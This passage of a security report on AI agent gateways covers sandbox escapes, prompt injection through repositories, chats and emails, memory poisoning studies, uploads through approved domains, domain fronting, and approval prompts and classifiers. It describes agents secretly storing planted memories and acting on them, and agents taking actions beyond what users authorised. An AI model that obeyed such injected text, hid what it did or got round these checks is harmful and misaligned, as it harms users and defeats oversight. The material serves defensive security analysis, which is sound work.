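Google lowered the severity of both the editor-task flaw and the Seatbelt flaw because the user must first trust a poisoned repository or be deceived. The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them* relays a report that Google patched neither flaw. It also includes Pillar's response that developers take this risk every day when they use an agent.

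Lisichkin adds that the attack needs very little deception. The injected text ends with an ordinary request for the user to restart the editor. Even without that request, the task would presumably run the next time the user reopened the project.

Pillar's evidence for the handoffs is strong, since its researchers demonstrated each one on a released product. Its evidence for how easily a stranger could start the attack is weaker. The researchers usually gave the agent the instructions directly, and they argue that the same text would work from a README file or a code comment. That depends on how well the model resists injection, which they did not measure, so Google's lower rating is defensible on that point.

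### Settings that load before the user agrees

Editors and coding agents often prompt users to confirm that they trust a folder before running anything from it. The prompt protects users only if it appears before anything runs, and in the Claude Code flaws mentioned earlier, it appeared too late. In Anthropic's example, a developer downloads a repository only to review a proposed change, and a hook from the repository runs on their computer before the prompt appears.

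In this case, an outsider supplied the file and the agent had not yet done anything. Pillar's cases happen after the user has agreed to trust the folder. The user's answer is based on what the folder contains then, but the agent may add a hook later. NVD's *CVE-2026-48124 Detail*, the entry for Cursor's hook flaw in the US vulnerability database, covers both a malicious workspace and a file that the agent created. A program that relies on a trust question should therefore ask again when a file that can start commands changes.

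### What a gateway reads back

On a gateway's host, OpenClaw itself is often the next program to read what the agent wrote. It loads instruction and memory files from the workspace into later sessions, some of which may have more authority than the session in which the agent wrote the files.

Suppose an operator sets workspace access to `rw` and uses `non-main` mode, which runs commands from group chats in a container and commands from the owner's private chat on the host. A stranger's text in a group chat leads the agent to add a line to AGENTS.md, which the sandbox permits. The next time the owner writes to the agent, OpenClaw includes that line in the context of a session with a shell on the host. If the model follows it, the attacker's command runs outside the sandbox. With `mode: "all"`, the command would run in a container, although the agent could still misuse its messaging tools.

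OpenShell's default `mirror` mode can create the same route, because OpenClaw copies the workspace back to the host after each command. OpenClaw recommends this mode to people who also edit the files on the host. The alternative, `remote` mode, copies the workspace into the sandbox once and never copies changes back. The operator then has to fetch any results they want to keep, and loses them if someone recreates the sandbox first.

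According to a May 2026 copy of the documentation, the `ro` and `none` settings restrict writing under OpenShell as they do elsewhere. An operator can check this by having a sandboxed command try to create a harmless file in the workspace, then looking for the file on the host.

### Poisoned memory

A memory file can cause harm without containing commands. In one example from *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a University of California, Santa Cruz study of OpenClaw, an attacker plants a false note in the agent's memory saying that the owner sends weekly work summaries to an outside address. When the owner asks for the summary to be sent as usual in a later session, the agent emails confidential material to the attacker, and every step after the planting looks like normal work.

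Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report a widely repeated success rate of 87.5% for this kind of attack against OpenClaw in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*. They assumed an attacker who can send the victim one email and receives no feedback. They trained a language model to write such emails by letting it practise on a simulated agent. The model scored well if the agent stored the false memory and did not mention it to the user.

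To test the emails, Zhang and colleagues sent each one through a real mail server to an inbox that also contained harmless messages. After the agent processed the inbox, a user in a separate session asked an ordinary question to which the false memory was relevant. An attack counted as successful only if the agent stored the memory, did not reveal this in its visible reply, and later behaved differently. Another language model judged the outcomes.

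The 87.5% figure is 49 of 56 test cases for OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 running in the background. The table shows how the result changes with the user's involvement.

| How the agent read the email | Memory stored | Reply revealed nothing | Later behaviour changed | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheduled background check | 96.4% | 100% | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| The user asked it to check the inbox | 94.6% | 82.1% | 87.5% | 75.0% |
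| The user also asked what it had done | 67.9% | 7.1% | 48.2% | 1.8% |

Readers could easily take false comfort from the 1.8%. Asking the agent for an account of its actions usually made it disclose the attack, but it still stored the false memory in about two thirds of cases and acted on it in nearly half. Asking helps only if the user reads the answer and deletes the entry, and nobody is there to ask during a scheduled run.

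Zhang and colleagues' selection of cases also raises the headline figure. They began with 200 candidates, inserted each false memory directly into OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and kept the 108 that changed the agent's behaviour. They trained on 52 of these and tested on the other 56. The result therefore applies to memories already known to work on that combination of gateway and model. If all 92 discarded candidates would have failed, the rate over the full set would be about 47%. With only 56 test cases, the 95% confidence interval for the headline figure runs from about 76% to 94%.

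Five simpler, handwritten kinds of injection never succeeded against GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6, while the trained attacker succeeded 71.4% of the time against Sonnet 4.6 in Anthropic's agent software. Similarly, IronCore Labs, a security vendor, emailed a long list of known injection patterns to OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 and could not get them to work. Newer models, such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, may resist attacks better. A filter that inspected incoming emails missed about 92% of the attacks, so operators can't count on filtering to stop attacks the model doesn't resist.

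*ZoneClaw* (2026), which proposes dividing an agent's memory into zones, measured how poisoned memories affect an agent's later actions. It tested Sonnet 4.6 in four scenarios, with 15 trials in each setting. The planted memory caused the intended harm in 53% to 100% of trials. In one scenario, the agent secretly copied an outsider on emails in 80% of trials when a user started the task and in 60% when the task ran on a schedule. Whenever that attack succeeded, the agent also completed the task correctly, so the user had no failed task to investigate.

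Studies disagree about how readily OpenClaw reads its memory back. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found OpenClaw considerably less vulnerable than Hermes Agent, and attributes the difference to Hermes loading its stored memory into every session, while OpenClaw looks up memories only when the agent searches for them. Zhang and colleagues treat files such as MEMORY.md as part of every session's context. In background runs, their attack worked about equally well on both gateways, with 87.5% success on OpenClaw and 82.1% on Hermes. When the user had asked for the inbox check, it succeeded 75.0% of the time on OpenClaw and 51.8% on Hermes, and Hermes's replies revealed the attack more often. Both descriptions of OpenClaw's memory could be partly right, because OpenClaw loads its long-term files automatically but the agent has to search its daily notes. Zhang and colleagues trained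 their attacker to target the automatically loaded files by cutting its score to a fifth when the memory ended up in searchable notes.

Making memory files read-only can defend against injections, but it also stops the agent from saving what its owner asks it to remember. *Your Agent, Their Asset* reports that protecting the files reduced successful injections by up to 97% but blocked legitimate updates almost as often. Anthropic expects that more products will have to check stored text with classifiers at the start of each session. Until such checks are reliable, a person can approve new entries, which is practical for a few notes a week but not for a constant stream.

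### Who reads what the agent writes: an example

The five-person company from the earlier example gives its bot read-only access to the workspace. The staff now want it to save corrected documents and repaired scripts, so the administrator considers switching to `rw`. She first lists everything a sandboxed command could write with that access, who would read it next, and what that reader is allowed to do.

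| What a command could write | Who reads it next | The reader's authority | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | Later commands in the same container | The sandbox's own permissions | None needed |
| Instruction files, memory files and skills | Later sessions of the agent | The agent's tools and the bot's logins | Read-only mount |
| The list of background tasks | Scheduled runs | The same, with nobody watching | Read-only mount |
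| Corrected documents | Employees, and the bot when it answers questions | Employees may act on a false figure | Review against the original |
| Scripts | The developer who runs them | The developer's account and saved logins | Review, then a test on a separate machine |
| Git settings, editor tasks and hooks | The developer's editor or coding agent | The same, without a decision to run anything | Separate machine |
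| Python environments | An editor extension | The same | Separate machine, or a fresh environment built by the developer |

The safeguard a file needs depends largely on the authority of whatever reads it. Temporary files need no extra protection because the next command to read them has no more rights than the one that wrote them. Instruction files need a read-only mount because they influence every later session, and the staff rarely need the bot to change them. Review suits documents and short scripts, which a colleague can read in full, but works poorly for a Python environment, which can contain thousands of files.

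The list shows that `rw` would give the bot far more than the staff asked for. The administrator can instead leave the workspace at `ro` and add one writable bind mount, an empty folder outside the workspace where the bot saves its results. The bot can also save proposed memory notes there, and she can copy them into the memory file after reading them.

With the new folder, the table's rows about instruction files and background tasks no longer apply, but a manipulated agent could still create Git settings, editor tasks or a Python environment there, so staff should not open the folder in an editor on their laptops. The administrator can set up a small program on the host that copies out only the expected documents and scripts, without any hidden folders or links. A developer then runs the scripts in a virtual machine that holds none of the company's logins. The virtual machine also limits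 the damage from programs that read the files but aren't in the table, such as an editor extension installed later.

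## Limiting the agent's tools, credentials and network access

The developer's virtual machine in the last example holds none of the company's logins, so a hostile script running there has none to steal. Capability restriction applies the same principle to the agent by removing the tools, credentials and network routes its work does not require.

### Which tools an agent gets

OpenClaw decides which tools an agent has through several layers of rules. A profile supplies a starting list, and the operator can add allowlists and denylists for the whole gateway, for a model provider, for one agent or for sandboxed sessions. OpenClaw makes a tool unavailable if any denylist names it, and a non-empty allowlist blocks everything it does not name. Let *A*₁ to *A*ₙ be the allowlists, with an empty one counting as every tool, and *D*₁ to *D*ₙ the denylists. The agent's tools are then:

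*T* = (*A*₁ ∩ … ∩ *A*ₙ) ∖ (*D*₁ ∪ … ∪ *D*ₙ)

Adding another list can only shrink *T*. The `alsoAllow` setting can widen an existing list, but an agent still cannot use a tool added this way for the whole gateway if its own allowlist omits that tool.

The rules match tools by name, regardless of what the tools can do. To make an agent read-only, the operator therefore has to deny `write`, `edit` and `group:runtime`, a shorthand for the tools that run commands and code, unless the sandbox or the host enforces the read-only limit.

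Tool policy applies before the sandbox, so turning on a sandbox does not restore a denied tool. This matters most for tools that work through the gateway, outside the sandbox, because the operator can limit them only by denying or configuring them. Denying the shell tool, `exec`, also protects against sandbox configuration mistakes, because the agent then cannot use a shell command to exploit a badly chosen mount.

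OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions* recommends denying four tools to agents that handle untrusted content. `gateway` can read the configuration, which may expose secrets, and can start updates. `cron` creates jobs that keep running after the chat ends. `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send` let the agent start other sessions or message them. The strictest configuration in OpenClaw's *Hardened baselines* also denies the shell and file tools, and operators then restore tools for agents they trust.

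OpenClaw's sample profile for a public agent does not follow this advice. It denies the shell and file tools but allows `sessions_spawn` and `sessions_send`. The profile limits which sessions the agent can see, but an operator who copies it should still remove both tools unless the agent needs them.

OpenClaw also blocks non-owners from using `gateway` and `cron`, whatever the configuration. This check depends only on who triggered the current turn. If the owner asks the bot to summarize a group chat, a stranger's text enters a run that has the owner's tools. An agent that regularly reads such text should therefore lack the dangerous tools even when its owner makes the request.

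Chat agents usually keep the `message` tool, which by default can send across conversations and chat services. A manipulated agent in a public Slack channel could use it to write to the operator's contacts on WhatsApp. Two settings limit sending to the current conversation, but they do not restrict reading messages or administering a channel.

Some tools let an agent do less than the service behind them allows. Apache Magpie, a project whose agents process security reports, has a Gmail tool that reads mail and drafts replies but never sends them. This limit holds only while the agent has no other way to use the tool's credentials. One version of the tool keeps its Google token in a file on the host. An agent with a shell that can read the file and connect to Google can do whatever the token permits, so the operator has to restrict the token as well as the tool.

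### Keeping keys outside the sandbox

Agents often have access to keys that nobody meant to give them. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* describes how this commonly happens. A developer's terminal loads several keys as environment variables at startup, and every program the agent starts inherits them. Anthropic warns that even a read-only code folder may contain database passwords, package-registry tokens or private keys. NVIDIA recommends starting a sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the current task requires.

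Many tasks require a credential. The usual solution is a proxy outside the sandbox. The agent sends its request without the credential, and the proxy adds it, forwards the request, and returns the response to the agent. The proxy can also log requests and block those to unapproved addresses.

Most web services use HTTPS, and an ordinary proxy forwards encrypted traffic without being able to change it, so it can't add the key. The operator can install a certificate in the sandbox that lets the proxy decrypt each request, add the key and encrypt it again. Alternatively, the agent can call a custom tool that makes the authenticated request outside the sandbox. This avoids the certificate but requires writing a tool for each service.

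In OpenClaw's version, the operator stores a protected secret and the agent receives a placeholder string. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets*, a proxy replaces the placeholder with the real key only in requests to hosts that the operator has tied to that key. If an injected command sends the placeholder to an attacker's server, the attacker cannot use it. The proxy is off by default. Docker's sandboxes also use placeholders and retrieve the real key on the host.

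Keeping the key in a proxy prevents theft of the key but not its misuse. An agent that can use a payment service through the proxy can still make any payment the key allows. OpenClaw acknowledges this limit and adds that a permitted service might include the key in its reply. An agent with a shell on the host may also be able to read credentials from files. A key with fewer rights reduces the damage from misuse, which is why Anthropic considers an agent with read-only access to a database suitable for far more uses than one that can write to a live system.

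A short lifetime limits how long a stolen credential is useful. NVIDIA suggests a broker that issues short-lived tokens on demand. Claude Cowork gives its virtual machine a token with reduced rights for each session, and Anthropic can revoke that token without revoking the user's own.

#### OpenClaw's cloud workers

OpenClaw combines several of these measures in its cloud workers, temporary machines that carry out a session's coding work. A worker can call only a fixed list of gateway functions, which excludes operator commands. For each assignment, the gateway issues a new credential that expires after ten minutes. The gateway stores only a hash of the credential, from which nobody can practically recover the original. The worker's model calls normally go through the gateway, so the worker does not need the model provider's key. The full transcript stays on the gateway.

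A manipulated agent on an OpenClaw cloud worker could use the company's GitHub rights during a turn. According to OpenClaw's *Cloud worker security model*, the worker receives the gateway's shared GitHub token for each turn and stores it in a temporary folder. Commands running under the worker's account can read the token while it is there, and a background process from an earlier turn keeps the token it started with. OpenClaw's overview says that a worker holds no standing model, GitHub or cloud credential. The two descriptions can both be correct if "standing" means permanent.

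OpenClaw also relies on the cloud provider's firewall to restrict the worker's outgoing traffic. If the operator does not set those restrictions, an injected command can send the GitHub token or the source code anywhere. A short-lived gateway credential does not prevent either leak.

### Network routes and what they permit

NVIDIA's red team considers network controls mandatory. Without them, an attacker can copy data off the machine and open a remote connection to explore it.

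The safest setting is no network access, which is the default for OpenClaw's local containers. If the agent needs some access, the operator can leave the container offline and connect it to a proxy on the host through a socket, a local channel between programs. The proxy is the only way out, and it forwards requests only to destinations on an allowlist.

Domain fronting can bypass a proxy that checks only the hostname. It works because many websites share the servers of large content-delivery networks. The request shows the proxy the hostname of an approved site on such a network, but its encrypted part contains the hostname of another site. Anthropic and Apache Magpie both list this as a limit of their hostname filters. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can compare the two names.

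Two cases from Anthropic show what these limits have to withstand. Both come from the company's own account.

#### A prompt that the user pasted

The first is the internal exercise of February 2026 described earlier, in which Claude Code followed a pasted prompt and sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside server in 24 of 25 runs. The model's defences could not help because the instruction came from the user. Anthropic adds that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. It concludes that only limits on the environment work here, namely network controls that block the upload and file limits that keep the credentials out of reach.

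The 24 runs measure how reliably one prompt worked, so they don't give a general success rate for such attacks. Anthropic's conclusion doesn't depend on that rate, since either the file limit or the network limit would have stopped all 25 runs. By default, however, Claude Code's sandbox denies network access but lets commands read files, so only the network limit would have applied. If a developer later approves a few domains, the file limit becomes more important, because the data may be able to leave through one of them.

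Because the Slack thread about the prompt was also a risk, Anthropic's staff added a canary string, a distinctive piece of text, to the thread so that they would notice if one of the company's agents picked it up.

#### An upload to an approved domain

The second case involved Claude Cowork, and Anthropic learned of it from outside researchers. Cowork's network allowlist included `api.anthropic.com` because the product cannot work without Anthropic's service. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them through Anthropic's Files API. The proxy forwarded the request because its destination was approved, and the files ended up in the attacker's Anthropic account.

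The virtual machine and the allowlist both worked as designed, but allowing Anthropic's own domain had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account. Anthropic had treated the allowlist as a filter on destinations, and now thinks of each entry as granting a capability.

Suppose *N* is the set of approved domains, *K* the set of keys that the agent can present, and auth(*d*, *k*) everything that domain *d* lets the holder of key *k* do. The allowlist then permits:

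⋃ auth(*d*, *k*), for all *d* in *N* and all *k* in *K*

The operator chooses *N*, but an attacker can add to *K* by writing a key into any file the agent reads. Removing the company's own credentials from the sandbox does not prevent this.

Anthropic's fix reduced *K* to a single key. A new proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's service and forwards only requests that carry the session's token, so an upload with any other key fails. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data from elsewhere. The proxy runs inside the virtual machine because Anthropic's servers cannot tell Cowork's requests from other customers'. Code that gained root access there, as in the SharedRoot attack, might be able to tamper with the proxy.

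Operators can check their allowlists for services where an attacker could also open an account. NVIDIA's NemoClaw starts with an allowlist that includes GitHub and Telegram, where anyone can open one. Unless the policy also restricts the kinds of requests the agent can make, a manipulated agent could use an attacker's token to publish the company's files there. NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any allowed endpoint.

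The company cannot make GitHub reject other people's tokens, but its own proxy can remove any token the agent supplies and insert the company's, which it keeps secret from the agent. The proxy should also refuse requests that publish or upload anything, because the agent could otherwise post private files in a public discussion under the company's account.

### What each removal costs

| What the operator removes | What this prevents | What stops working |
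|---|---|---|
| The shell | Commands chosen by an attacker | Running scripts and analysing large files |
| Scheduled jobs | Attacks that continue after the chat | Reminders and weekly reports |
| Messages to other conversations | Leaks from one chat to another | Passing a Slack question to someone on WhatsApp |
| Keys that the agent can read | Theft of the key | Programs that calculate with the key, for instance to sign a request |
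| Long-lived tokens | Use of a stolen token days later | Long jobs, unless something renews the token |
| The network | Uploads and remote control | Web searches and package downloads |

Few users of a team bot will miss the `gateway` tool, but removing the shell takes away the reason many people install a gateway. It is easier to start with only the tools, keys and network destinations that one task needs than to start with everything and look for things to remove. Tight limits also let an agent work with less supervision. Anthropic, for example, provides a ready-made container for Claude Code so that it can run without a person approving each action.

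A restriction on the whole gateway removes a capability for everyone. Splitting the work between agents can preserve more capabilities, because each agent loses only those that its part of the job does not need.

### A mail assistant in two parts

The five-person company's email agent only summarizes messages from customers, but the staff now want it to also look up orders and prepare replies. A single agent that did all three would have what Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* lists its three capabilities as access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. A hostile email could direct such an agent to look up other customers and send their details to the attacker.

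The administrator therefore divides the work between a reader and a worker.

| | Reader | Worker |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One customer email at a time | Checked fields from the reader, and requests from staff |
| Tools | None that act on anything | Order lookup, a sandboxed shell and a tool that saves drafts |
| Credentials | None | None it can read; the lookup tool adds a read-only key outside the sandbox |
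| Network | None | None from the shell |
| Can send email | No | No; an employee sends the drafts |

OpenClaw's *Gmail PubSub triggers* gives a configuration for the reader agent. A separate program watches the mailbox and forwards each new email to the gateway, so the agent needs no mail login and cannot search older messages. The agent handles each email in a separate run and container, without access to the workspace. Its only tool is `session_status`, which the configuration keeps because OpenClaw stops a run if an allowlist leaves no tools.

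The administrator has to set a rule that names the reader agent. Otherwise, OpenClaw's Gmail connection starts the default agent with all its usual tools. The connection gives each email a separate session, which keeps the conversations apart but doesn't restrict the agent's tools.

The reader still has to pass its output to the worker. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* suggests passing on a summary, but an attacker can influence it. If the email contains "tell the next agent to export the customer list", the reader may repeat that instruction in its summary. Anthropic warns that splitting agents can make matters worse if the second agent trusts the first one's output more than the original email. Anthropic describes returning structured facts instead of raw text.

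Here, the reader could fill in three fields: one of eight categories, one of three levels of urgency and a six-digit order number. A small program on the host rejects anything else and passes the rest to the worker. There are 8 × 3 × 1,000,000 = 24 million possible messages, so each carries at most about 24.5 bits, roughly as much as three characters of text. Even an attacker who fully controls the reader could not fit a written instruction into a message.

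The attacker can still choose any of the 24 million messages. They can make a complaint look unimportant, or report a problem with an order that doesn't exist. They can also enter another customer's order number, without any prompt injection. The worker would look up the order correctly and draft a reply to the attacker that contains that customer's address. The host program can prevent this by addressing every draft to the email address registered for the order, rather than the one the question came from.

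The administrator also has to block routes that bypass the three fields. The reader's transcript contains the original email. A sandboxed worker cannot read that transcript, but the administrator also narrows session access and turns off messaging between agents, since the host program needs neither.

The split makes the system less convenient than the company wanted. The worker can't answer a question that doesn't fit the eight categories, and it never receives an attached photo of a damaged product, so an employee has to handle those emails. The employee may paste a difficult email into the worker's chat. The stranger's text would then reach an agent with a shell and access to customers' orders, which is why the worker also has no network connection and cannot send email.

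## Deciding which commands may run: allowlists, approval prompts and classifiers

The worker in the mail example keeps its shell because it has to run scripts. If an agent needs a shell, the operator can add a check that decides whether each command may run. The check can be a fixed list, a program, a person or a second language model.

OpenClaw's version, exec approvals, covers commands that run on a real host, either the gateway's own machine or a paired node. OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026) compares it to a safety interlock, in which the policy, the allowlist and, where required, the user must all agree. A later edition of OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* lists three settings:

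- `security` refuses all host commands (`deny`), permits only listed ones (`allowlist`) or permits everything (`full`).
- `ask` prompts a person never (`off`), only for commands that are not on the list (`on-miss`) or every time (`always`).
- `askFallback` decides what happens when a prompt is due but OpenClaw cannot reach anyone to answer it.

The defaults are `full` and `off`, so an operator who wants approvals has to turn them on.

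### Why the text of a command is a poor guide to its effect

A command's effect can depend on the machine's state, which includes its files, variables, settings and installed programs. If a command is harmless in one state and harmful in another, a checker that examines only the command must be wrong in one of them.

Part of the problem is that the shell rewrites a command before running it. For example, it replaces `$TARGET` in `rm -r $TARGET/cache` with the variable's value. If the variable is empty, the command deletes `/cache`, a folder at the top of the disk. *CARE* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a flaw of this kind in Claude Code, whose check for read-only commands failed on text that the shell rewrites and on abbreviated options.

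Someone who approves an interpreter command such as `python3 report.py` approves whatever code the file contains. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, OpenClaw ties the approval to the script and refuses to run it if the script has since changed. If OpenClaw cannot identify exactly one file to tie the approval to, it does not issue an approval. Approvals are still only guardrails because OpenClaw does not "semantically model every runtime/interpreter loader path", such as a script loading a second file.

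An interpreter can also run code passed on the command line, without a file. GitLab's *GHSA-8mf7-vv8w-hjr2* (2026) describes a flaw in OpenClaw's list of small text filters that may run without approval. If an operator added Python to this list, OpenClaw applied a permissive general profile, and the agent could run any Python code. OpenClaw now has a strict setting that requires explicit approval for such code.

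Saved approvals need similar care. If a user permanently approves `timeout 60 python3 report.py`, an entry for `timeout` would permit every program started through it. According to *Exec approvals advanced*, OpenClaw saves the inner program instead, or nothing if it can't safely identify that program.

#### The `git show` finding

OpenAI's Codex had a list of commands that it treated as safe whatever their arguments, and it ran them without asking the user or using the sandbox. One was `git show`, which normally displays information about a change to a project. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes Day 5* (Fogel, 2026) reports that `git show` has an option that makes it write to a file. An agent that followed injected text could use this option to plant settings that later ran an attacker's program with the user's rights. OpenAI fixed the flaw (severity 8.6) in version 0.95.0 on 4 February 2026.

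The reviewers who first handled the report could not reproduce the attack because the model refused the injected instruction. Fogel replied that refusal is probabilistic, so the design's security depends on what happens when the model complies. Nothing else would have stopped the attack here, because listed commands skipped both the approval prompt and the sandbox. If they skipped only the prompt and still ran in the sandbox, a mistake in the list would do much less damage.

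*WS-2026-0013* (2026), an entry in the security company Mend.io's vulnerability database, describes the repair. Codex now inspects the arguments and any settings that the command overrides, and asks for approval unless the command only reads. This works only if Codex interprets the command exactly as the shell does. MITRE's *CVE-2026-19591* (2026), published in September, records a case in which Codex and Microsoft's PowerShell interpreted one marker differently, so Codex again treated as safe a Git command that writes files. OpenClaw's command filter failed in a similar way in Claw Chain.

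Cohen and colleagues conclude that a policy has to consider the exact command, its arguments, the folder, the settings in force and the possible side effects. These make up most of *s*, and a list of command names includes none of them.

Some rules cannot be expressed as a list. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examines security rules that developers write into Claude Code's instruction files. Claude Code's permission patterns match commands, paths and internet domains, so they cannot enforce a rule such as "never commit secrets", which depends on what a file contains. By an automated count, built-in controls could enforce 16.6% of the rules, but human annotators supported a much lower figure.

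### Programs that check commands

CARE, the checker that Liu and colleagues built, analyses the whole command. It first converts the command to a standard form by removing wrappers and decoding disguised text, without running anything. It then calculates four scores: *m* for the kind of program and its options, *f* for the files involved, *p* for matches with 139 known risk patterns, and *t* for suspicious structure. Reading a system file scores low and writing to it scores high. The total is:

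score = 0.3*m* + 0.3*f* + 0.3*p* + 0.1*t*

CARE allows a command that scores below 0.15 and blocks one that scores 0.35 or more. In between, it blocks the command if one piece of evidence is strong enough by itself, and otherwise sends the command to a language model to decide. For example, one test command would have left a program running after the shell closed. It had *m* = 0.6 and zero for everything else, so it scored 0.18, and the language model blocked it.

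In a test of 549 commands, CARE blocked 167 of 220 dangerous ones (75.9%) and 3 of 329 safe ones (0.9%). It took 2.3 milliseconds on average and needed the language model for only 23 commands. A list of 22 text patterns caught 17.3% of the dangerous commands, and a reconstruction of the defence that Shan and colleagues proposed for OpenClaw caught 57.3%.

CARE did less well on commands from other sources, where it blocked 8% to 13% of the safe ones, partly because Liu and colleagues had deliberately included harmless commands that look dangerous. They also had a language model write 600 attack commands, which they ran in a container. Without a guard, 74.8% succeeded. CARE's fixed rules alone reduced this to 37.3%, but adding CARE's language model raised it to 52.5%, because the model released commands that the rules had flagged. The same model had written the attacks, which may explain why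 it let so many through.

CARE examines one command at a time, so it can miss an attack spread over several ordinary-looking commands. It also can't determine whether the user wanted a folder deleted, because it has no access to the conversation.

#### Invalid is not the same as harmful

*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) reports a higher detection rate, but for a different problem. Its verifier looks for commands that cannot work as written. It checks the syntax with the shell's parser, confirms that the program exists, and compares the options with those in the program's help text.

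Althoubi tested the verifier on 9,930 commands for 482 programs. Of these, 1,986 were valid, and he had made the other 7,944 invalid by inserting a nonexistent program, broken syntax or a false option. The verifier caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones. The syntax and program checks caught half of the errors with no false alarms. All 198 false alarms came from real options that the verifier had failed to find in the help text. Althoubi therefore suggests blocking a command only when it fails the syntax or program check, and giving a warning about a doubtful option.

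A command that deletes the customer database can pass all three checks, and so can a well-formed command from an attacker. Althoubi assumes an agent that makes mistakes in an environment without attackers, and leaves defense against attackers to a sandbox. It is also unclear how many mistakes there are to catch, since all 42 of the Claude-written commands he tried were valid. The verifier takes about 2.6 milliseconds per command once it has read a program's help text, and it can save an agent some failed attempts. But an operator should not count the 95.8% as protection against harm.

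### What happens when people approve commands

Unlike these checkers, a person can take into account what the user wanted. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before the agent changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic noticed approval fatigue within weeks. Users approved about 93% of the prompts, and they paid less attention to each one as they received more. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97%.

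Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Once per session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

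The testers worked in a practice environment, where a wrong answer had no consequences for them, so people may be more careful on their own machines. But the practice environment does not explain why attention fell so much during a session. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was announcing an automatic replacement for the approval prompts.

Many users also switch the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had created a rule that automatically approves certain shell commands. Anthropic found that 5% allowed every command and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission checks disabled.

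A better way to reduce prompts is to sandbox commands so that fewer need approval. When Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code and let commands run inside it largely without asking, the number of prompts fell by 84%. People also seem to consider some requests more carefully than others, since Claude Code users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent presented for approval. A plan describes a whole piece of work in ordinary language, so it may be easier to judge than a line of shell code.

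Experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupt the agent more often while it works. Supervising this way requires someone who is watching and can tell when the work has gone off course. Anthropic expects this to become harder as agents write more complicated commands and work in groups. This kind of supervision is unsuitable for a gateway's unattended jobs.

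### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode gives most of these decisions to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks an action. The classifier checks every action except the use of read-only tools, commands that the user's narrow rules permit, and edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Claude Code suspends broad rules, such as one that permits all Python commands, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the check.

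The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might make a bad action seem justified, or tool results, which might contain injected text. A fast first stage gives a yes or no and is biased towards blocking. If it blocks the action, a second stage reasons about the same input and may allow it.

| Anthropic's test | First stage alone | Both stages |
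|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Attempts to send data out missed, out of 1,000 artificial ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action goes beyond what the user authorized, although the agent is trying to help. With only 52 examples, the 95% confidence interval for the true miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For instance, asking the agent to clean up a proposed code change does not authorize it to overwrite the project's history.

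#### Later figures

Anthropic's August 2026 post contains newer results, but no new miss rate for overeager actions in real sessions. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers caught only six of the commands it allowed, so using both would have blocked 943.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial examples, and Anthropic used some of them to improve it. The miss rate over all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also improved on attacks that Anthropic had not received, which suggests that it was not merely fitted to known examples.

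Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 prompt-injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. This is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models with no permission checks.

Auto mode did much worse in an independent study, which BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes. The study gave Claude Code four kinds of administrative work, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, in 128 variations. Auto mode let through 115 of 142 unauthorized actions (81.0%) and blocked 22 of 111 authorized ones (19.8%). BestHub explains that the study deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, so its result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. The classifier was also only partly responsible, because 93 of the 253 actions never reached it. Among those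 that did, the miss rate was 70.3%. The result matters for gateways because vague requests for work on shared systems are common in team chats.

According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), which its author checked against version 2.1.322, interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026. Sessions that a program starts, including those that use Anthropic's Agent SDK, begin in manual mode, so a gateway built on Claude Code uses auto mode only if its developer chooses it.

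### Harmful commands are rare

Suppose an agent issues 10,000 commands, 10 of them harmful. With auto mode's original error rates, the classifier stops 10 × 0.83 = 8.3 of the harmful commands and lets 1.7 through. It also blocks 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless ones, so only about 8 of the 48 blocked commands are harmful.

In general, if *h* is the share of harmful commands, *r* the share of these that the check catches, and *b* the share of harmless commands that it blocks, the proportion of blocks that are justified is:

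*hr* / (*hr* + (1 − *h*)*b*)

The result here is about 17%. The next table applies the same calculation to other published error rates. Those rates come from different tests, so the rows illustrate the trade-off but do not rank the products.

| Check | Harmful commands stopped | Harmful commands let through | Harmless commands blocked |
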